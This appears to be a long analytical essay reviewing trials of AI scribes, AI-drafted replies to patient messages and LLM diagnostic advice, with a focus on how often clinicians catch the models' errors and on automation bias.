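Two randomized trials published since late 2025 tested whether ambient scribes make doctors' work easier. In one of them, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to use Nabla, use DAX, or work as usual. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time in their notes than the control group did, while DAX users showed no significant change. Both groups scored better on burnout questionnaires. On a task-load scale from 0 to 400, DAX users scored about 40 points better than the control group and Nabla users about 32 points better, although the Nabla result narrowly missed statistical significance.

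Physicians in the trial reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, and there was one mild safety event. But physicians can report only the errors they notice, so the trial probably undercounted omissions.

The other trial was at UW Health in Wisconsin. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that 66 physicians and other practitioners received a scribe in three waves, in random order, and that burnout scores fell. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the scribes saved about 22 minutes of documentation a day. Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health, who co-authored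 a paper on the trials, gives a range of 7 to 22 minutes a day across the three products. In a post reprinted by OncoDaily, he warns that some of these figures may be too high because they rely on Epic's usage data.

A much larger study without random assignment had similar results. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians at five US hospital systems who adopted a scribe saved 16 minutes of documentation time a day and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* adds that 1,809 of the 8,581 clinicians in the study adopted a scribe, and that the time saved is per eight hours of scheduled patient time. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* reports that after-hours EHR work did not fall significantly.

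Saving a quarter of an hour a day seems too little to explain the better burnout scores. Clinicians may benefit more from being able to listen without typing or trying to remember every detail, which would leave them more working memory for the patient. The cardiologists wrote that eye contact and listening improved immediately.

Expectations may also have affected the burnout scores, which come from questionnaires, because everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe. In the Stanford pilot, two thirds of the physicians felt the software saved time, although the measured saving was at most 2.9 minutes on the typical summary and was not statistically significant.

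Studies without a control group should carry less weight. In one such study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but enthusiasm for a new tool or a quieter month could have caused some of that drop. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that includes the UCLA trial, rates the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited. Its pooled results suggest that scribes reduce burnout on average, but another hospital that adopts them could plausibly see no benefit.

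### The work of checking

The measured savings already include whatever checking the clinicians did. If they checked too little, part of the saving came at the patients' expense.

A doctor who sees 16 patients a day and signs a 29-sentence note for each would sign 464 sentences a day. Two extra seconds on each sentence would take about 15 minutes, nearly the whole saving in the five-hospital study. (The two seconds are hypothetical, but finding a half-remembered remark in a transcript would take longer.) In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated primary care visits, a scribe reduced documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit. But the visits were not significantly shorter once providers had reviewed and edited the notes.

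Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed clinicians at a large hospital and its medical university in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026 about how much they check AI-written documentation. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least weekly. Most of them used ChatGPT, typically for referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they verified 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two thirds (64.3%) had encountered an error that could have affected a patient.

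This result affects how many errors get through. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 notes contain an important error, and that clinicians catch 80% of the errors in notes they check line by line. If they check every note, 10 errors get through. If they check 70% of the notes and catch nothing in the rest, 22 get through. The second figure is somewhat too pessimistic, since clinicians may catch obvious errors while skimming and save careful reading for the riskiest notes. On the other hand, people tend to overstate how careful they are.

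Users who trusted the tools more checked less. Users who had found a serious error checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for the others. Finding an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. If finding an error does make people more careful, hospitals could train clinicians with a few drafts that contain known mistakes. The survey covered only one hospital, and the analysis included only 40% of the staff invited, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

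*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health covering 100 admissions. Trainee doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. A hospital that measured only the amount of editing would have concluded that the AI drafts were better. Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the trainees may also have edited less because the AI text was already well organized and most of their usual edits concern style.

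If an AI scribe leaves clinicians less exhausted, they may read more carefully. But tired people are bad at checking mostly correct text for rare errors, whereas writing a note forces them to go back over the visit. Abdelqader and colleagues warn that scribes may slowly weaken the habit of writing one's own account of a patient. I think scribes are probably still worth using for visit notes that the doctor signs within minutes. The benefit is much less clear for summaries of long records, because the reader has no memory of the events to check them against.

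### Linking each sentence to its source

Linking each statement in a summary to the passage it came from can make checking faster. A doctor who doubts a dose can click on it and read the original note instead of searching through hundreds. Companies have begun to sell this feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* describes summaries that link to the supporting information in the chart, but the company's description doesn't show that the links are correct.

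The Stanford software also added citations, and the physicians in the pilot never reported a wrong one. They reported missing information most often (25%), followed by factual mistakes (20%) and invented content (2%). If these percentages are shares of summaries, they can't be compared with the rates per fact or per sentence.

The order of the three is still informative. Links help readers check what a summary says, but they don't reveal what it leaves out, such as an allergy. So a summary can be unsafe even if every citation is correct. The citations could even make readers less careful, if they take them as proof that somebody has checked the whole record.

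The pilot also can't show how much the citations helped, because every physician had them. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the pilot had only 11 physicians and no control group. A better test would plant hallucinations and omissions in summaries, give clinicians the same summaries with and without citations, and measure how many of each type of error they catch in a fixed time.

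The doctors who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues used an interface that highlighted the closest match in the transcript for each sentence they reviewed in the note. It also did the reverse, which made gaps in the note easier to find. These doctors were paid £5 per note and had no patients waiting. A clinic could use a reduced version that shows only the few unmatched transcript remarks most likely to matter, such as those that mention a drug, an allergy or a new symptom. Software would have to choose those remarks and could miss one, but the doctor would still have some possible omissions to check.

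## AI drafts of replies to patients' messages

When a language model drafts a reply to a patient's message, the clinician who sends it is usually the last person who could catch an error. The reply goes straight to the patient, who may act on it the same evening, whereas an error in a clinical note, such as a missing drug, may later be noticed by a colleague.

### Four errors in 18 drafts

Biro, Ratwani and colleagues used a simulation, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025, to test how often doctors catch such errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area took part. They each reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients.

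Four of the drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani list in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds some detail. The table's middle column gives a plausible consequence of each error, but the study did not measure these consequences.

| Error in the draft | What the patient might do | Physicians who missed it |
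|---|---|---|
| Misspelled name of a medicine | Ask for or take the wrong drug | At least 13 of 20 |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Skip a dose or get it at the wrong time | At least 13 of 20 |
| Urgency of a possible blood clot misstated | Wait instead of getting urgent care | At least 13 of 20 |
| Possible diabetic ketoacidosis in a child not mentioned | Treat the child at home | 15 of 20 |

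The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four. Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each draft, at least four physicians edited the text but left the error in.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Fifteen considered the drafts safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply with an error in it during the task.

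The study measures how many of the model's errors physicians catch. It can't show whether they would have written better replies without drafts, because all of them worked from drafts. A tired doctor writing without a draft might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug.

### The child with a stomach bug

The message about the child described what Medical Economics calls "textbook signs" of ketoacidosis, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Both conditions commonly cause vomiting and stomach pain, so the advice would have sounded reasonable to anyone who already assumed the child had a virus.

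In a real clinic, the doctor could check the draft against the child's record. If the child had known diabetes, the record would show the diagnosis and an insulin prescription, and either would make vomiting much more alarming. But many children are diagnosed with diabetes only when they develop ketoacidosis. Their records might contain nothing relevant, so the doctor would have to recognise the signs in the message, or ask whether the child had been unusually thirsty or losing weight.

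Five physicians flagged the omission, and the other 15 sent a reply that did not address it. A parent who followed such a reply would probably keep the child at home with rest and fluids, even though the child needed insulin in hospital and could become critically ill within hours. Seeing the doctor's name on the reply might also make the parent slower to seek help elsewhere.

### A finished draft and a full inbox

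Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations, which their study did not test separately. People find it harder to think of alternatives once they have seen an expected solution, and they check a text less critically when it agrees with what they already believe. The participants may also have become less vigilant because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error.

A draft also lets the doctor judge whether the text reads well without first deciding what is wrong with the patient, a decision the doctor would have to make before writing a reply. The stomach-virus advice presumably read well.

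Physicians have little time to look beyond the message and the draft reply. Biro and Ratwani write that primary care physicians receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients. The message and the draft typically appear together, but opening the rest of the record takes more clicks. Spending one extra minute in the record for each message would add about 50 minutes to the day.

The model may not have had that information either. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, gave the model the patient's message and selected items from the record, such as age, allergies, medicines and future appointments. If the decisive fact is in a specialist's letter, a draft based on such a selection will leave it out, and only a clinician who opens the letter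 can add it.

### Earlier evidence from cancer care

Researchers had seen signs of this problem in 2023. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered invented messages from cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. They judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, as did the drafts about the clot and the child.

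The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to the original drafts than to the oncologists' unaided replies. The original drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell the patient to come in, and more likely to explain the condition or suggest self-care.

When two oncologists answered the same message without a draft, they agreed little on what to include, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they edited the same AI draft, their agreement rose to 0.52. Chen, Guevara and colleagues see this consistency as a possible benefit, but they also suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment instead of using the draft to word their own. I find the suspicion more persuasive, because two people who lightly edit the same text will agree even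 if the text is wrong.

### Time spent in real inboxes

Hospitals introduced drafts mainly to save clinicians time, and several have measured whether they do. The table gives median times per message in seconds.

| Deployment | Step | With a draft | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, 2023 | Reading, before starting a reply | 31 | 26 |
| UC San Diego, 2023 | Writing the reply | 65 | 70 |
| Groningen, 2024 | Reading, before starting a reply | 53 | 34 |
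| Groningen, 2024 | Writing the reply | 74 | 88 |
| Groningen, 2024 | Total | 153 | 157 |
| New York, 2023–24 | Total | 331 | 355 |

The San Diego study has the strongest design. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 other physicians who got none. The table shows only the group that started first, before it got drafts and four to six weeks after. Across all groups, drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but that could be due to chance.

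More reading time is disappointing if the aim is efficiency, but it is a good sign if it means physicians are checking the drafts. If a hospital later reports that reading time has fallen, the drafts may have improved, or physicians may have stopped reading them closely.

In Groningen, clinicians chose for each message whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply, so the messages in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of the draft's text. Replies with mostly discarded drafts had the longest median total time, at 171 seconds. Drafts therefore save time overall only if the small savings from good ones exceed the time lost on bad ones.

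The New York study covered 75 staff at a large health system. They started from a draft only 19.4% of the time, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports the median times in the table, and reports that reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

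Even a brief look at each unused draft can offset the time that drafts save. Suppose that AI drafts replies to 100 messages, staff reply to 20 of them, and four of those replies start from a draft, each saving 24 seconds. The total saving is 96 seconds, which staff would use up by looking at each of the other 96 drafts for one second.

Clinicians may still benefit from AI drafts that don't save them time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a Stanford pilot in which reading and writing times did not change but clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. The pilot compared clinicians before and after the drafts were introduced, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

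### Newer models

All of these deployments used models from 2023 or earlier, and later studies have mostly compared texts rather than timed clinicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the best models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. Gemini's drafts contained about 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but the clinician would have deleted about 80% of the text.

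The paper's comparison with human replies makes that result look less poor. When one clinician's reply served as the draft for another, it reduced edits by only 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they tell patients that a general draft may not be able to do much better on this measure, and a draft that differs from one clinician's reply isn't necessarily wrong.

More importantly for safety, Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas three small models with minimal instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Training the models on examples that included questions raised their rate of asking about symptoms to 29%. For the child with possible ketoacidosis, a draft that asked about thirst would have been safer than one that explained stomach viruses, even if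 the parent had to write back.

The choice of model also matters. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts for 51 selected messages. Clinicians rated the drafts from Epic's software below those from two systems that a hospital ran itself. The gap was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. The clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

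### Does an unedited reply mean an unchecked one?

Hospitals can easily count how many drafts go out unchanged, but that count may be a poor measure of oversight. In live use, few drafts seem to go out unchanged. In one deployment that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% with few or no edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need to edit drafts before sending. The much higher figure in the simulation, 35% to 45%, may partly reflect its instructions, which asked physicians to review and edit drafts that many clinicians would have ignored in a real inbox.

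Counting the drafts that physicians send unedited can overstate or understate how often they miss errors. A correct draft needs no edits, so a physician who has checked it carefully can be right to send it unchanged. In the simulation, a hospital that counted only unedited drafts would have found seven to nine failures per faulty draft, when there were at least 13. Physicians may change the greeting or tone but leave the medical content alone, much as trainees at NYU Langone edited AI discharge summaries less than their seniors thought necessary.

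Technical safeguards can have the same weakness. The software in Groningen did not let clinicians send a draft directly, so they had to open it, but they could still send it without checking it. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of safe use, although they measured time and word overlap, not errors. In San Diego, replies included a default statement that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" the text. One published draft already contained that statement before any physician had reviewed or edited it.

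Audit logs could provide a better measure. The San Diego and New York teams already used them to time each step, so a hospital could also use them to count how often clinicians open the patient's record between reading a message and sending the reply. The count would not prove that they looked at the right page.

### Errors in the drafts that clinicians use

Ignoring bad drafts is a form of oversight. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an LLM to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from real inboxes at Stanford between October 2024 and January 2025. The LLM found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with visible faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer.

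The same analysis suggests that clinicians missed subtle omissions. Missed escalation, where the draft fails to direct a patient to more urgent care, was 1.1 percentage points more common in used drafts. This is consistent with the simulation, but the evidence is weak. The LLM found only 36 errors in all the used drafts, so one or two errors could account for the difference. It also matched a physician's exact error labels in only half of a 100-message sample. It examined the drafts, not the replies patients received, so some clinicians may have fixed the errors before sending.

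### From the simulation to a real clinic

A simulation can measure the share of errors that doctors catch because the researchers know where the errors are. In a real inbox, nobody knows how many errors went out unnoticed, and researchers can't ethically plant errors in replies to patients. But a simulation with 20 physicians gives only a rough estimate. If 13 of them miss an error, the share of similar physicians who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%.

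Doctors could do better or worse in real practice than in the study. A doctor who has known a child for years may remember the child's diabetes without opening the record, and doctors have more reason to be careful with a real patient than a fictitious one. But doctors are often interrupted while answering real messages, and fewer than four in 18 real drafts may contain errors, so they could be less vigilant.

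In a deployment, harm also depends on how often clinicians use the drafts, because an error in an ignored draft doesn't reach the patient. Suppose clinicians use 20% of 1,000 drafts, 5% of the used drafts contain an important error, and clinicians miss two thirds of those errors, as in the simulation. About seven errors reach patients. If a better model halves the error rate but clinicians use 60% of the drafts, ten errors reach patients. The rates of error and use are invented. Some of those patients might have received an equally bad reply from an unaided doctor, so the net harm could be smaller than these counts suggest.

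Biro and Ratwani suggest that software highlight critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. This could well help with the misspelled drug, but not with the child's case, because that draft didn't mention diabetes. Software can also let clinicians tell the model what to change instead of editing the text directly. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), where nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, this took less effort but introduced errors.

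Software might reduce errors about urgency by hiding the draft until the clinician has read the message and chosen how soon the patient needs care. It could then warn the clinician if the draft suggests less urgent care. This would add one click per message, and the clinician would make a judgment before the draft could influence it. The warning would not help if the clinician made the same mistake as the draft, such as blaming a stomach virus, and a clinician with 50 messages might soon click without thinking. So a hospital should test the system with drafts that contain deliberate errors before relying on it.

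## Physicians given wrong advice, and a warning meant to help them notice

A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis has read the case and can form her own view first, whereas the doctors in the inbox simulation started from a finished reply. This might help her catch the model's mistakes. Two randomized trials led by Ihsan Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested whether physicians catch such mistakes. The first measured how much wrong advice lowered physicians' scores, and the second tested a warning shown beside the advice.

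### Errors in three cases out of six

The first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to check the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

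Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

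About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, so haste is probably not the main explanation for the lower scores. (The evidence on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse is mixed.)

The 14-point average understates the loss in the cases where the advice contained errors. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on the cases with errors. If the 30% who didn't read the advice also lost nothing, those who did read it lost about 40 points on those cases.

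Not all of this loss is automation bias, because the control group had correct advice. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, mistakenly describes the comparison as one with "unassisted physicians". Suppose, hypothetically, that a physician would score 75% on a case alone, 85% with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice. The gap between the two groups would be 28 points, of which 18 would be harm from the wrong advice and 10 would be the benefit of the correct advice that only the control group received.

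The trial also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it can't show that training in AI is useless. An earlier trial by the same team found that such training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. Trained physicians may therefore diagnose more accurately overall and still follow some bad advice.

### A child with earache

A more direct way to measure automation bias is to record physicians' answers before and after the advice, and count how often they change a correct answer to follow wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, argues that this method separates automation bias from other errors of judgment.

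*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 259 primary care physicians and medical students in Sweden. Participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Every photograph came with the same case history of a boy aged one and a half who had had earache and a cold for three days. Participants had to decide whether the eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it without acute infection, or showed an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a new order, this time with a probability for each diagnosis. They thought an AI had produced these probabilities, but one of the researchers had made them up. The highest probability was on the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and on a wrong one for three.

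One of those three shows a cloudy eardrum that does not bulge, and one of the small bones of the middle ear is easy to recognize through it. The right diagnosis is fluid without acute infection, because an acutely infected eardrum typically bulges.

Suppose the AI wrongly suggests acute infection. William's earache and cold seem to support it, and the eardrum is cloudy in both conditions, so a doctor who looks for signs that the AI is right will find several. The eardrum's position counts against it, but the doctor has half a minute to notice. If she accepts the suggestion, she may prescribe antibiotics that William doesn't need.

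On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 41% without the suggestion to 25% with it, while on the other 18 it rose from 67% to 83%. Participants therefore did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, an effect the Lahore trial could not test. The three photographs were harder than the rest even without suggestions, and people may be easier to mislead when they are already unsure.

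Hedman and colleagues conclude from an index of automation bias that the most experienced physicians, those with at least 11 years of practice, "were not misled". Their own accuracy figures contradict this conclusion. On the three photographs with wrong suggestions, the experienced group's accuracy fell 20 points, from 56% to 36%, compared with 18 points for medical students. The experienced physicians did better with wrong advice mainly because they started with higher accuracy.

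Experience protected readers more in a mammography study that Sánchez reviews, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The Lahore trial, with 22 physicians in each group, is too small to compare experience levels precisely.

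### An accuracy reminder and a traffic light

In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested whether a warning could help. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time both groups got the same flawed advice, but one group also saw a two-part warning.

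The first part showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel when the physician opened the recommendation. It was meant to remind them that the model makes mistakes. The second part showed a percentage and a coloured light for the particular case.

The trial's registration, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, describes how the software set the light's colour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the three ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. The table gives examples with invented ratings and a usual accuracy of 90%.

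| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 70%, 60% | 75% | Red |
| 98%, 98%, 80% | 92% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model's low rating indicates serious doubt, but the average hides it. Showing the lowest rating instead would have turned the light red, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement could be anywhere from barely useful to as large as the whole loss in the first trial. The result is promising for a change that is so easy to add, but another team should repeat the trial.

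The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, the reminder or the light, because the same physicians saw both. The reminder seems weaker. Half of the advice in this trial was wrong, so if ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard datasets was high, the reminder made the advice look more reliable than it was. A trial with four groups (no warning, the reminder, the light, and both) could separate their effects.

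### Did the warning make physicians more selective?

A good warning should make physicians doubt wrong advice without changing how they use right advice. The 7.6-point difference alone doesn't show that this happened. Half of the advice was wrong, so physicians who had become more suspicious of all of it could also have scored higher.

The table gives two hypothetical ways to reach 7.6 points, assuming all six cases count equally. The last column applies the same changes to a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong.

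| Effect of the warning | Cases with wrong advice | Cases with right advice | Average in the trial | Average with 5% wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians doubt only wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Physicians doubt all advice more | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

Both warnings look equally good in the trial, but in the clinic the second would make physicians' diagnoses worse. So the separate results for flawed and sound cases matter more than the average. The registration also included a planned comparison of the effect across the colours, which would be useful because an orange light beside a wrong recommendation might reassure a physician more than no light would.

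### Could a product show such a signal?

The signal would be fairly easy to build. A product could send each recommendation to three models and average their ratings. This would add cost and delay, and the hospital would have to share the patient's details with up to three companies. In the trial, the researchers prepared all the recommendations in advance, and physicians could not question the model.

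Making the signal accurate would be harder. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations to make them wrong, so GPT-5.1 was rating text it would probably not have written. When a model makes its own mistake, the wrong answer is the one it ranked as most plausible, and other models trained on similar text may rank it highly too. In the psychiatric triage test, models gave high confidence ratings to all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. Averaging ratings from three models should work better than having one model rate itself, but it will probably miss more real errors than planted ones.

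False alarms would also be more common in a clinic. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong, about nine in ten red lights would be justified. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the light would turn red for 40 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones. Physicians who find that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them.

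A developer could check this before launch by collecting model errors that nobody planted and counting how many turn the light red.

### Rejecting correct advice

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a model that is right. In the best-known example, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to solve six complex vignettes with either ordinary reference tools alone or those tools plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

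If the physicians had obtained the same answers from GPT-4 and copied them, they would have done much better. The trial didn't measure why they failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions, or seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it because it conflicted with their first impression.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it first or as a second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial, so they probably still miss or reject some good advice.

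Two studies counted both kinds of mistake: the Swedish eardrum study and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The second tested 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered a question, saw an LLM-based system's answer and sources, and could then change their answer. The researchers had not planted the system's errors.

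| | Eardrum study | Dermatology study |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: did not switch to the right answer | 746 of 1,530 (49%) | 61 of 171 (36%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: gave up the right answer | 174 of 322 (54%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

In the dermatology study, physicians were about as likely to accept a piece of wrong advice as to reject a piece of correct advice. They rejected correct advice far more often overall, because the system was usually right. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

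The eardrum study's figure of 49% for the share of correct AI advice that participants rejected may be too high. The paper reports that participants were right 75% of the time when using the AI, but its counts imply 70%. The discrepancy involves only photographs on which the AI was right, so the share of correct advice rejected could be as low as a third.

Physicians sometimes reject correct advice because they can't see what it is based on. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that their scepticism often came from a lack of visible evidence. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong adopted the system's correct answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one of its sources supported it, and in 34% if they did not. Physicians were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer that seemed to be supported. Those who were right gave up their own answer for the system's wrong one in 15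 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

Warnings could make this problem worse. A red light beside a correct but surprising diagnosis gives the physician another reason to dismiss it, and a second opinion is most valuable when the diagnosis is surprising.

### Planted errors and real ones

An obvious objection to the Lahore trials is that no hospital would use a tool that was wrong half of the time. Every model that Rao and colleagues tested named the right final diagnosis in over 90% of attempts when it had all the information. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, and each wrong one did as much damage as in the first trial, the average loss would be about 1.4 points instead of 14. The first trial is therefore a poor estimate of how much harm wrong advice does across a hospital, but a better estimate of what happens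 to a patient whose doctor gets wrong advice.

Even that estimate could be too low. A physician who notices one absurd recommendation will probably read the next one more carefully, and the first trial gave physicians three chances to notice one. Errors in a real tool are rarer, so physicians have longer to become less careful between them. The mammography researchers allowed for this by making the first ten suggestions correct, and their readers then followed the wrong ones very often.

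On the other hand, real errors, unlike planted ones, make automation bias look larger than it is, because models tend to fail on hard cases and physicians get many of the same cases wrong without AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study. But if the 39% is roughly right, doctors would have made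 most of these mistakes without seeing the AI's suggestion.

Evidence from ordinary care also suggests that the problem is real but smaller than in the experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of older software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots.

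The dermatology results allow a rough estimate of how often advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good. Physicians corrected 64% of their wrong answers when the system was right and gave up 35% of their right answers when it was wrong. Suppose a physician is right 70% of the time alone, follows advice at these rates, and is no more likely to err on cases the AI gets wrong than on others. She benefits as long as the advice is wrong in fewer than about 44% of cases. For a physician who is right 90% of the time alone, the limit falls to about 17%, because she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose.

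By this estimate, the flawed advice in Lahore would have harmed both physicians. Advice that is wrong one time in ten would help both, though it would help the expert only slightly. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly found that an LLM's suggestions improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not specialists' diagnoses.

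## Clinicians using AI against the clock

The physicians in the first Lahore trial had about 12 minutes per case, but a doctor in a busy emergency department may have to decide in one or two. There is a simple argument that having less time makes an AI's errors more dangerous. Hurry weakens the doctor's own judgment, so she relies more on the AI. She also has less time to check its advice, so she misses more of its errors.

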